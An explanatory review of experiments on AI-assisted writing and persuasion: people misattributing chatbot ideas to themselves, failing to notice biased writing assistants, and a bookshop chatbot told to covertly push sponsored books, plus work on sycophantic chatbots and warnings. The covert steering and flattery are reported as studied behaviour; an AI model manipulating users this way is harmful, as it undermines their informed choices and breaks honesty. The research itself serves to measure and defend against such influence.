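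Participants came up with half of the ideas and wrote half of the sentences alone. For the rest, they used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini. They could paste its text into the answer box and delete parts of it, but couldn't type anything of their own. The researchers varied the two steps separately, so participants wrote some sentences from the chatbot's ideas, and the chatbot wrote some from theirs.

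About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and answered the same question about the wording. They also rated their confidence in both answers from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work.

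| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The most striking figure is the 37.7%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. When participants had put one of the chatbot's ideas into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own more than 60% of the time. They remembered much better who wrote the sentence, perhaps because they could see the sentence but had to reconstruct the idea behind it.

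Using AI also made people a little less likely to recognise their work at all. They recognised about 98% of the sentences when they had done both steps alone, and 88% when the chatbot had helped with both.

Some participants who claimed a chatbot's idea as their own may not have misremembered. Claiming an idea counted as wrong if the participant had pasted its keywords from the chatbot, regardless of what they added afterwards. One participant pasted the keywords "Resilient Infrastructure" and wrote a sentence about tough buildings, lower damage costs and faster recovery. A week later, that person could reasonably have thought that the "underlying idea" included the details they had added. Somebody could also have typed an idea into the chat, received it back in better words and pasted it. But these ambiguities probably can't explain the whole drop from 92.4% to 37.7%.

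### Confident and wrong

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. When they had done everything alone, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about whose idea it was than in wrong ones. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, the difference was less than one point. So if Ruth feels sure that she thought of an argument she has since put into her own words, her certainty is poor evidence that she did.

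At the end of the study, participants estimated what percentage of their answers had been correct. Zindulka and colleagues found that they overestimated their performance by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. People who gave higher estimates for ideas were not reliably more accurate (the correlation was 0.13, which could be chance).

The 12% may exaggerate the overconfidence. When scoring actual performance, the researchers counted it as an error if someone failed to recognise one of their own sentences or claimed to recognise an unseen one. But they asked people how many ideas they thought they had "assigned correctly", and participants may have considered only the ideas for which they had named a source. The confidence ratings avoid this problem because people rated each answer separately.

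### Separating memory from guessing

Suppose a participant recognises a sentence from the week before. Either they remember where the idea came from, or they don't and have to guess. Let *d* be the chance that they remember and *a* the chance that they say "AI" when they guess. If *d* is the same for the AI's ideas and their own, then:

P("AI" | AI idea) = d + (1 − d)a

P("AI" | own idea) = (1 − d)a

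People can correctly credit the AI with an idea by remembering its source or by guessing, but they can wrongly credit it only by forgetting the source and guessing "AI". Subtracting the rate of wrong credit from the rate of correct credit therefore leaves *d*, the part that comes from memory.

When participants had written the sentence, they said "AI" for 37.7% of the chatbot's ideas and 7.6% of their own (100 − 92.4). That gives a *d* of 0.377 − 0.076, or about 0.30, and an *a* of 0.076 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.11. When the chatbot had written the sentence, they said "AI" for 79.3% of the chatbot's ideas and 36.0% of their own.

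| | Remembered the idea's source (*d*) | Said "AI" when guessing (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrote the sentence | about 0.30 | about 0.11 |
| AI wrote the sentence | about 0.43 | about 0.63 |

Memory differs somewhat between the two rows, but guessing differs far more. When people forgot who had the idea, they seem to have inferred it from who wrote the sentence. This would also explain why they did fairly well when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, since they often guessed "AI" and that was the right answer.

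Outside the laboratory, it is sensible to guess that whoever wrote a sentence also had the idea, since that is usually true. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately separated the two roles. Conversations with a persuasive chatbot may also separate them, because people restate the chatbot's arguments in their own words when they reply.

This calculation is a simplified illustration and does not come from Zindulka and colleagues. Its weakest assumption is that people remember the source of their own ideas and the AI's equally well, because people generally remember what they produced better than what they were shown. If we instead let memory differ between the two kinds of ideas, but still assume it doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence, the same four percentages imply that people remembered the source of about 50% of their own ideas and 27% of the AI's. When they didn't remember, they guessed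 "AI" about 15% of the time for sentences they wrote and 72% for sentences the chatbot wrote. The memory estimates change a good deal under this assumption, but the difference in guessing remains.

Zindulka and colleagues fitted a fuller model that also allows for people failing to recognise a sentence, or claiming to recognise one they had never seen. They estimated an 86% chance of recognising an old sentence and a 29% chance of accepting an unseen one. When people recognised a sentence, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the wording 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they said "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for wording, a slight bias towards claiming ideas as their own and a stronger one towards attributing wording to the AI.

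The 39% is close to the simplified estimates of 0.30 and 0.43. The 43%, though, is an average over two very different situations, because the fuller model gives each participant a single guessing rate for ideas, regardless of who wrote the sentence. Zindulka and colleagues report that their model doesn't fully reproduce how answers to individual sentences vary together, and they advise reading its estimates as averages.

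Neither model distinguishes a guess from a misleading memory. A participant might clearly remember working on an idea and take this as proof that it was theirs. The models would count that as guessing, although it wouldn't feel like guessing to the participant. People's high confidence in their wrong answers and the experiment by Perfect and Stark both suggest that this happened. Others may have looked at the style of the sentence, since 58% of participants said writing style could help them decide.

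### When people only read what the AI wrote

People who read an AI's answer without working on it have even less to help them remember where an idea came from. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested 101 German speakers using a method called "Who Said What?". Participants imagined that they were preparing for a pub quiz and read 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three websites had content written by AI and three had content written by people. After another short task, participants took a surprise test with the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they had to say whether it was new and, if not, which website it came from.

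The method depends on the pattern of mistakes. Someone who read a statement on ChatGPT's page and remembers only that an AI wrote it will choose one of the three AI websites, so a wrong answer will still name an AI. Someone who doesn't remember even that will name human-written sites too. If people's mistakes stay within the right category more often than they would by guessing, they must have remembered something about whether the author was an AI.

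Participants showed very little sign of remembering which statements came from AI. They detected whether a statement was old or new an estimated 79% of the time, but they remembered the specific website for only 1% of AI-written statements and 5% of human-written ones. When they had forgotten the website, they remembered that the source was human 12% of the time and that it was an AI 0% of the time. This difference could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 5 and 6 points.

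As Metzger and colleagues acknowledge, people may have paid no attention to the websites. Nobody had told them that the source would matter, and it hardly matters for a pub quiz. The result is better evidence about what people notice than about what they can remember. It probably applies more to AI summaries in search results than to Ruth, who knows she spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot but has trouble remembering which arguments came from it.

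### Adapting the test to persuasion

For a persuasion study, researchers can replace the sentences about ocean plastic with arguments from each person's own conversation. The chatbot should begin by asking for the person's reasons, because otherwise many people will type too few arguments to test. Two coders who don't know how the person's opinion changed can then divide the log into separate arguments and mark who first made each one. Ruth would then see four kinds of argument, mixed together.

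| Kind of argument | Example for net zero | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the chatbot | Insulation would lower heating bills | Shows whether Ruth claims the AI's ideas |
| Raised by Ruth | Cleaner air would help her son's asthma | Shows whether she gives her own ideas away |
| Raised by one and developed by the other | Ruth mentions jobs and the chatbot describes retraining schemes | Shows what happens to shared ideas |
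| Never raised in her conversation | Less gas would need to come from abroad | Shows how she answers when there is nothing to remember |

For each argument, Ruth says whether it came up in the conversation. If she thinks it did, she says who raised it first and how sure she is. The shared arguments need a separate analysis, because "me" and "the chatbot" may both be defensible answers. They should still be included, since the results for reworked ideas suggest that people make the most mistakes about them.

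It is important to measure both how often people claim a partner's ideas as their own and how often they credit their own ideas to the partner. Many experiments on unconscious plagiarism only ask people to list their own ideas, so they can detect only the first error. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked people to list their partner's ideas too. A larger share of the ideas came from the wrong person when people tried to list their partner's ideas than when they tried to list their own. Counting only stolen ideas could make ordinary forgetting look like a self-serving bias.

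The most serious problem with testing memory after a persuasive conversation is that the chatbot argues for only one side, which could make memory look better than it is. Ruth could credit every argument for net zero to the chatbot and every argument against it to herself, and she would score well without remembering anything. This is a normal way to guess. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of attributing a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. To keep such guesses from inflating the score, researchers should compare arguments on the same side: the chatbot's points for net zero, Ruth's own points for it, and points for it that she hasn't seen.

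The wording could also give the source away. Researchers should rewrite all the arguments, including Ruth's, in the same plain style and at about the same length. Unseen arguments can come from other participants' conversations about the same policy, so an argument that is new to Ruth is familiar to somebody else. This makes the seen and unseen arguments equally plausible across the whole study. Zindulka and colleagues used invented proposals with proper names, such as "AquaClean" kelp that collects plastic, for some of their unseen sentences. They expected people to reject these fairly easily, but people correctly rejected only 61%.

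Chatbots also tend to write far more than their users. If the chatbot supplied nine of the ten arguments, someone who always answers "the chatbot" will be right 90% of the time. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the AI's arguments and the person's own, and try to test people on similar numbers of each.

The log doesn't record what Ruth had thought of before the conversation, so researchers should ask "Who first mentioned this in the conversation?" and then "Had you thought of it before?" They could check the second answer by having people list their reasons a few weeks before the conversation, although making the list might affect how people respond to the chatbot.

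### Scoring the answers

Researchers can estimate guessing directly from the unseen arguments. Suppose a group of participants wrongly says that 200 unseen arguments came up in their conversations, and attributes 140 of them to the chatbot. These participants guess "AI" 70% of the time when there is no real source to remember.

Now suppose that, among the real arguments they recognise, the same participants credit the AI with 76% of its own arguments and 42% of theirs. If they guess about forgotten arguments as they do about unseen ones:

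Memory for the AI's arguments = (0.76 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.20

Memory for their own arguments = 1 − (0.42 ÷ 0.70) = 0.40

People remembered the source of one in five of the AI's arguments, and the rest of the 76% came from guessing. The 76% alone therefore overstates how well people know what the AI told them. This method also doesn't assume that people remember both sources equally well.

The calculation assumes that people guess the same way about unseen arguments as about forgotten ones, which may be wrong. Hollins and colleagues describe an "it-had-to-be-you" effect, in which people who falsely recognise something new usually attribute it to someone else, perhaps because they reason that they would have remembered it if it had been theirs. An argument that Ruth did discuss may feel more like her own, even if she has forgotten where it came from. Researchers can check how much this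 matters by repeating the calculation with several guessing rates. If memory for the AI's arguments looks poor at every rate, the conclusion is fairly safe.

Some people may know that an idea came from the chatbot and claim it anyway, because having good ideas is flattering. Offering a small payment for each correct answer would help rule this out. Perfect and Stark note that in earlier experiments people kept claiming other people's ideas that they had improved, even when they were paid to avoid it, so vanity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

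### Testing straight away and later

Testing people right after the conversation shows what they took in, but not how much of it they will remember later. People make many more mistakes after a longer delay. In one experiment by Hollins and colleagues, 19 people took turns with a partner to name things in categories such as fruit or furniture. After a day, they attributed 6% of their own answers and 9% of their partner's to the wrong person. After a week, the figures were 17% and 22%.

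Ruth should see each argument in only one session, because the first test could teach her the answer or make an unseen argument familiar. Researchers can randomly divide the arguments between a test on the same day and another a week later. In each session, they should ask her opinion of net zero before showing her any arguments, since reading them again might persuade her further.

The delayed session can also test for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. Researchers first noticed it during the Second World War, when the difference between soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*). The usual explanation is that people initially discount a message because they distrust its source, then stop connecting it with that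 source. In later experiments, people could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked, but they seem to have become less likely to think of it when they considered the topic.

The effect doesn't happen reliably. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the research and found that persuasion increased over time mainly when both the arguments and the reason for distrust made a strong first impression. The increase was larger when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message. This could be a problem for a notice at the end of a conversation that says "this chatbot was instructed to persuade you". Ruth might discount the arguments that evening and find them convincing a month later, when she no longer connects them with the notice. Researchers could test this by randomly giving the notice to half the participants, either before or after the conversation, and measuring everyone's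 opinions again later.

Finding that people misattribute arguments wouldn't show that the misattribution makes persuasion last. To test that, researchers could have all participants restate the same number of the chatbot's arguments in their own words, which should lead them to claim more of the arguments as their own, and then remind a random half of them who raised each one. If the reminder improves source memory and the reminded group's new opinions fade faster, misattribution becomes a much better explanation. Comparing people who restated arguments with people who didn't would be a weaker test, because restating an argument may also make people understand it better or commit themselves to it, and either could make the opinion last.

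### Showing people who contributed what

People wouldn't have to rely on memory if the chatbot's interface kept a usable record. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories that highlight which passages came from a person and which an AI suggested. They cite HaLLMark, a writing tool that records the user's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb, which colours human and AI ideas differently in a diagram. They also suggest that teachers and reviewers could ask for such logs with the finished work, since even honest people may misreport how they used AI.

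Their experiment supports the case for keeping records, but it didn't test whether records help, because participants had no access to their chats during the memory test. Most chatbots already save conversations, but someone who is sure an idea was their own has little reason to check. A short list at the end of the conversation, showing which arguments the person and the AI each raised, would reach people who don't suspect they need it.

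For persuasion, such a list should link each argument to the message where it first appeared. If an AI sorts the arguments, it will make mistakes, and people often accept an AI's account of their views without changing it. The list also needs a category for shared ideas. If Ruth complains about her gas bill and the chatbot responds with an argument about insulation, it would be misleading to credit only one of them. Even a perfect list would only record who said what, and Zindulka and colleagues warn that an AI's influence on someone's thinking is much harder to capture than its contribution to a text.

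Researchers could test the list by showing it to a random half of participants and giving everyone the source test a week later. They should check whether the list improves memory or only changes how people guess. Suppose people remember the source of 30% of arguments and guess "AI" for 11% of the rest. They would be right about 38% of the AI's arguments and 92% of their own. If the list reminds them that the chatbot contributed a lot, without improving their memory, they might guess "AI" for half of the arguments whose source they have forgotten. Their accuracy on the AI's arguments would rise to 65%, which looks like an improvement, but their accuracy on their own arguments would fall to 65%.

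## Testing whether people detect that the AI was steering them

Ruth could remember which arguments came from the chatbot and still think it was giving her a balanced overview. To detect the steering, she has to notice that the chatbot favoured one side, which is different from noticing that its arguments affected her. When researchers ask about both, they get quite different answers.

### Noticing the slant and noticing the effect

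In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is either good or bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

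People who had used an assistant also said whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and whether it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument.

| | Assistant shared their view | Assistant opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions weren't balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant influenced them | 34% | about 20% |

People who agreed with the assistant were less likely to notice its slant but more likely to say it had influenced them. Asking only one of these questions could easily lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about which group was more aware. The division between people who agreed and disagreed is approximate because the researchers asked about original views at the end of the study, after the assistant had slightly shifted those answers.

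The evidence that people missed the slant is fairly good. Raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported its assigned side, yet more than half of the people it disagreed with called it balanced. The survey question's wording isn't ideal, since a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced.

The evidence that people missed the influence is weaker. The share who said social media is good rose by 10 percentage points, which could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer, and the 20 to 34% who reported some influence would be more than enough to account for that. The assistant had a larger effect on what people wrote, making them about twice as likely to argue its side. Some of those who said it hadn't changed their argument were therefore probably wrong, but nobody can tell how many.

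*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments, which Dolan (2026) also describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier.

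People who used the biased assistant ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of them called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. Some may have been right, since an average shift doesn't mean everyone's views shifted.

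The assistant changed opinions more than the list of arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of its influence comes from getting people to include biased viewpoints in their own writing. This could also explain why people don't notice the influence, since few would think to look for it in their own essay. However, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. If the explanation is right, they must have picked up the ideas without the wording. Timing may matter too, because people read the list before they started writing but saw the suggestions as they wrote.

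### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books on display sponsored. Some people used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others used one of four versions of a chatbot:

- one that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally
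- one with instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book
- one that did the same, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels
- one with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the favoured books from a list of everything they had seen.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of their picks that were sponsored | Detection score |
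|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of a person's picks that were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. For the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias and 80.1% of their picks were right, which gives 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9%. (Some of the other rows don't multiply exactly, because the researchers averaged results over five language models.)

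The score is low mainly because most people didn't report any bias. Those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. A group in which 90% of people reported bias and then guessed at random which books were promoted would get almost the same score, because one book in five was sponsored (0.90 × 0.20 = 18%). Researchers should therefore report both the share of people who reported bias and how often those people identified the promoted books correctly.

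Oddly, 60% of the people who used the labelled version said they had noticed no bias, though all of them had received a warning and seen labels. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's recommendations. People may also not think of openly labelled advertising as "bias". Asking whether the chatbot had promoted some books more than others would be a fairer test of what they knew.

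### How many people were moved without noticing?

We can't tell which people the chatbot persuaded, but we can calculate the minimum share who were persuaded and didn't report bias. The persuasive chatbot raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with the chatbot that described every book neutrally, so it must have changed the choices of at least 34% of people. Only 22% reported any bias. Even if the chatbot changed the choices of all of those people, it also changed the choices of at least 12% who reported no bias.

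Hidden persuasion raised sponsored choices by 14 points, and nearly 15% of people reported bias, so the same calculation gives a minimum of zero for the share of people moved without noticing. Some people very likely were, but these figures don't prove it. The researchers also tested the hidden and labelled versions two weeks after the others, on new participants, so comparisons with the earlier groups aren't strictly randomised.

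Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Similarly, Velez and colleagues found that covert arguments had a very small effect in their eight-week experiment, and they conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect. The bookshop experiment is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because a 14-point increase in sales of sponsored books would matter a great deal to a shop.

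The persuasive chatbot's methods may help explain why so many people missed them. It praised the sponsored books, but it also described the other books flatly and added caveats about them. The flat descriptions and caveats predicted people's choices better than anything it did to promote the sponsored books, though this is only an association because the researchers didn't randomise which techniques the chatbot used. A shopper watching for a hard sell may not notice dull descriptions of the other books.

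### Counting false alarms

Every version of the bookshop promoted something, so we don't know how many people would have reported bias if there had been none. Some people are suspicious of any online recommendation. The search users who reported bias seem to have been mostly of this kind, because only 24.4% of their picks were sponsored, barely more than the 20% expected from picking at random.

The same hit rate can mean very different things, depending on how many people report bias after using a neutral chatbot. Suppose 22% of people who use a persuasive chatbot say it was biased. If 5% of the neutral group say the same, then by the correction for guessing described earlier for swapped faces, the share who really noticed is (22 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 18%. If 20% of the neutral group report bias, the share is (22 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 2.5%. The corresponding values of d′ are about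 0.9 and 0.1.

We can apply this to the real data by treating the search users' 11.7% as the false-alarm rate. The share who noticed the persuasion would then be about 12% for the persuasive chatbot and 3% for the hidden version. These are rough guesses, because a few search users may really have noticed the promotion, and people may be more or less suspicious of a chatbot than of a search page.

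False alarms can be common. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of people who hadn't seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI said they had seen one. Nearly all of them knew they were talking to an AI, so they may have assumed they had learned this from a label.

Researchers can measure false alarms and lucky guesses by including a chatbot that isn't promoting anything. In a bookshop study, they could mark a random fifth of the books as "sponsored" in their own records without telling the chatbot. The share of this chatbot's users who report bias would be the false-alarm rate. If those users then guess which books were sponsored, the share of guesses that match marked books would show how often people guess right by luck.

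Here too, researchers need to check the conversations as well as the instructions. If a chatbot without instructions raves about every fantasy novel, someone who notices the enthusiasm isn't raising a false alarm. In five of the conversations in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the model declined to persuade and offered a neutral comparison instead.

### Mistaking which side the AI was on

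People can notice that an AI is taking a side but misjudge which one. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people read short AI responses to factual claims and opinions. Each time, they said whether the AI had presented the claim as true or false, or whether it had agreed or disagreed with the opinion. They were wrong in 9.8% of cases, and more often when they had started out unsure of their own view.

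When people misread the AI's position, their beliefs moved away from its real position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they read it correctly. Some people who seem to resist an AI may therefore be following what they think it said. But participants reported what they thought the AI's position was and their own new belief on the same page, so some may have made one answer fit the other.

Asking Ruth "Which side did the chatbot favour: for net zero, against it, or neither?" is a better test than asking "Was the chatbot biased?" If the chatbot argued for net zero and she thinks it was biased against net zero, she hasn't detected the steering, but she would answer yes to the second question and be counted as having detected it.

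Researchers should compare a participant's answer with those of people who held similar views but talked to a neutral chatbot. People are quicker to see bias in something they disagree with, so opponents of net zero may say that even a neutral chatbot favoured it. If 50% of opponents say the persuasive chatbot favoured net zero and 30% say the same of the neutral one, much of the apparent detection comes from their own opinions.

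### Why some warnings work and others don't

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in people's opinions, though telling them should have helped if they were influenced because they didn't notice the steering. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, summed up the result as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

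In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a political issue. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

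The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across issues. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points, the warning reduced movement by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two methods weight the issues differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain. The warning clearly reduced movement, but it may not have halved it.

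One possible reason the two studies' results conflict is that they involved different types of influence. A warning can prompt people to discount a chatbot's arguments, but it's harder to discount an idea they have already built into their own essay.

The chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments also argued against each person's existing view, except for people near the middle of the scale. Almost everyone who read the warning therefore had a position to defend. The writing assistant took a fixed side on each topic, so some users already agreed with it and had little reason to be on guard.

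Timing is another possible reason. Orchinik and Rand asked for people's opinions shortly before the conversation, so people who had read the warning could repeat their first rating to avoid looking gullible. That would have been harder in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, because they had recorded opinions weeks earlier.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same warning to people who use a writing assistant and people who talk to a chatbot, and by randomly choosing half of each group to rate the issue beforehand. For now, the results of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* support Orchinik and Rand, since telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion there too. Only 79% of the people who saw that notice correctly recalled it, so a more noticeable one might reduce persuasion further.

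It's also unclear whether the warning made people better at recognising steering. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so people who had become less willing to listen to any chatbot would look just as well protected. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring. A better check would be to give the warning to people who then talk to a balanced, accurate chatbot, and see whether they learn less from it than people who saw no warning.

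### Knowing about the steering without resisting it

In the bookshop, labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%. But over half of the people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them. The share choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels could also have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 15 points, so the result doesn't show that they had no effect.

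Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. In the group with the persuasive chatbot, 37.6% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, and 32.4% kept it. Of about 152 people who had first kept their book, 26 switched to the money. The drop was about the same for the labelled and hidden versions, but it was only 1.2 points for the search page.

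The researchers think the chatbot really convinced people, because most of those who kept their book didn't change their minds. But the conviction can't have been very strong across the group, since almost two thirds of people had preferred a dollar from the start. Keeping the book also isn't necessarily a failure to resist, because someone who learns that a shop had a reason to recommend a novel may still want to read it.

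Flattery is a harder case because people have a reason to want to believe it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a longer version, which added that this can harm people's relationships and wellbeing. People who saw either warning trusted the chatbot less and thought it was less objective. But they were not significantly less likely to think they were in the right, nor significantly more willing to make amends. A basic label saying that the chatbot was AI, similar to those in some legislative proposals, had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

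The contrast in the title is stronger than the results support. The warnings reduced how objective people thought the chatbot was by 0.11 standard deviations, and their belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The data are compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were in the right, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect above 0.15 would matter. The evidence that the warnings did little to increase people's willingness to make amends is more convincing, at least for the longer warning, which probably increased it by no more than 0.09.

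The order of events in a study can also make it falsely appear that people notice influence but don't resist it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that used readings from their bodies to adapt its replies, and the researchers told everyone about this halfway through. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, while the change in their attitudes was less clear. But they might have given lower ratings in the second half simply because they were tired or bored. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell only a randomly chosen half of the participants.

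People can also resist steering that they haven't noticed. In the group with the persuasive chatbot, 38.8% chose an unsponsored book but only 22.3% reported bias, so at least 16% chose an unsponsored book without reporting any bias. They may have seen another book that they liked more.

To test whether noticing the steering protects people, a study can randomly give some of them help with detecting it, such as a warning that names the chatbot's goal, and then measure whether they both notice it more often and are less influenced by it. The warning might reduce the influence in some other way, for example by making people pay less attention to the chatbot. But this test is safer than comparing the choices of people who reported bias with the choices of those who didn't, because people who notice bias may be more sceptical to begin with. The choice could also affect the report, since someone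 who is pleased with a sponsored book may be reluctant to call the recommendation biased.

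## Comparing the reasons people give with what moved them

Ruth might know that the chatbot was arguing for net zero and that it changed her mind, but still be wrong about how. She says the energy figures convinced her. Perhaps she would have changed her mind just as much if the chatbot had given no figures and discussed her heating bills patiently. Nobody can determine this for Ruth alone, but researchers can test whether people in her position give the right reasons on average.

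### Where reported reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they pick a plausible cause, using theories of behaviour that they share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may well be right, but he may only be reporting why people generally enjoy parties, which a stranger could also have guessed.

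Nisbett and Wilson's most famous evidence is the stockings experiment, in which almost four times as many of the 52 shoppers preferred the rightmost pair as preferred the leftmost. They concede that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the experiment are mistaken about what introspection (looking inward at one's own thinking) should be able to reveal, an objection related to Newell and Shanks's.

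In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. The pairs made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected word doubled from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. But if 10% would have given the expected word anyway, a reason like that could be the whole truth for about half the students who gave that word. For the others, the cue may have reminded them of a brand they knew from home, in which case both influenced their answer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right that something else influenced them more.

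A third experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is the best model for research on persuasion. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had randomly varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed what effect such details would have. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the true effects and with the outsiders' guesses, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

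| Quality rated | Reports and true effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where common sense gives the right answer, but not about the other qualities. Outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

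That is a useful standard, but these results are weaker evidence than they look. Each correlation is based on only five details, and a correlation of 0.11 from five points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.86 to 0.90. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Two people can also reach the same answer in different ways, so an outsider's good guess doesn't prove that the reader was guessing too.

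If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should be accurate about how they were influenced by features that sound persuasive, such as statistics, and inaccurate about ones that don't, such as the order of the arguments. If an AI found an unfamiliar way to persuade, people would then have particular trouble reporting its influence, even when trying to be honest.

### When people do know their reasons

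Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people much more accurate. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then rated how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in a third with films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Given a description of the experiments with homes, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

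The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an outsider, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The outsiders' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is evidence of awareness. Participants may have noticed how they were choosing, or relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes.

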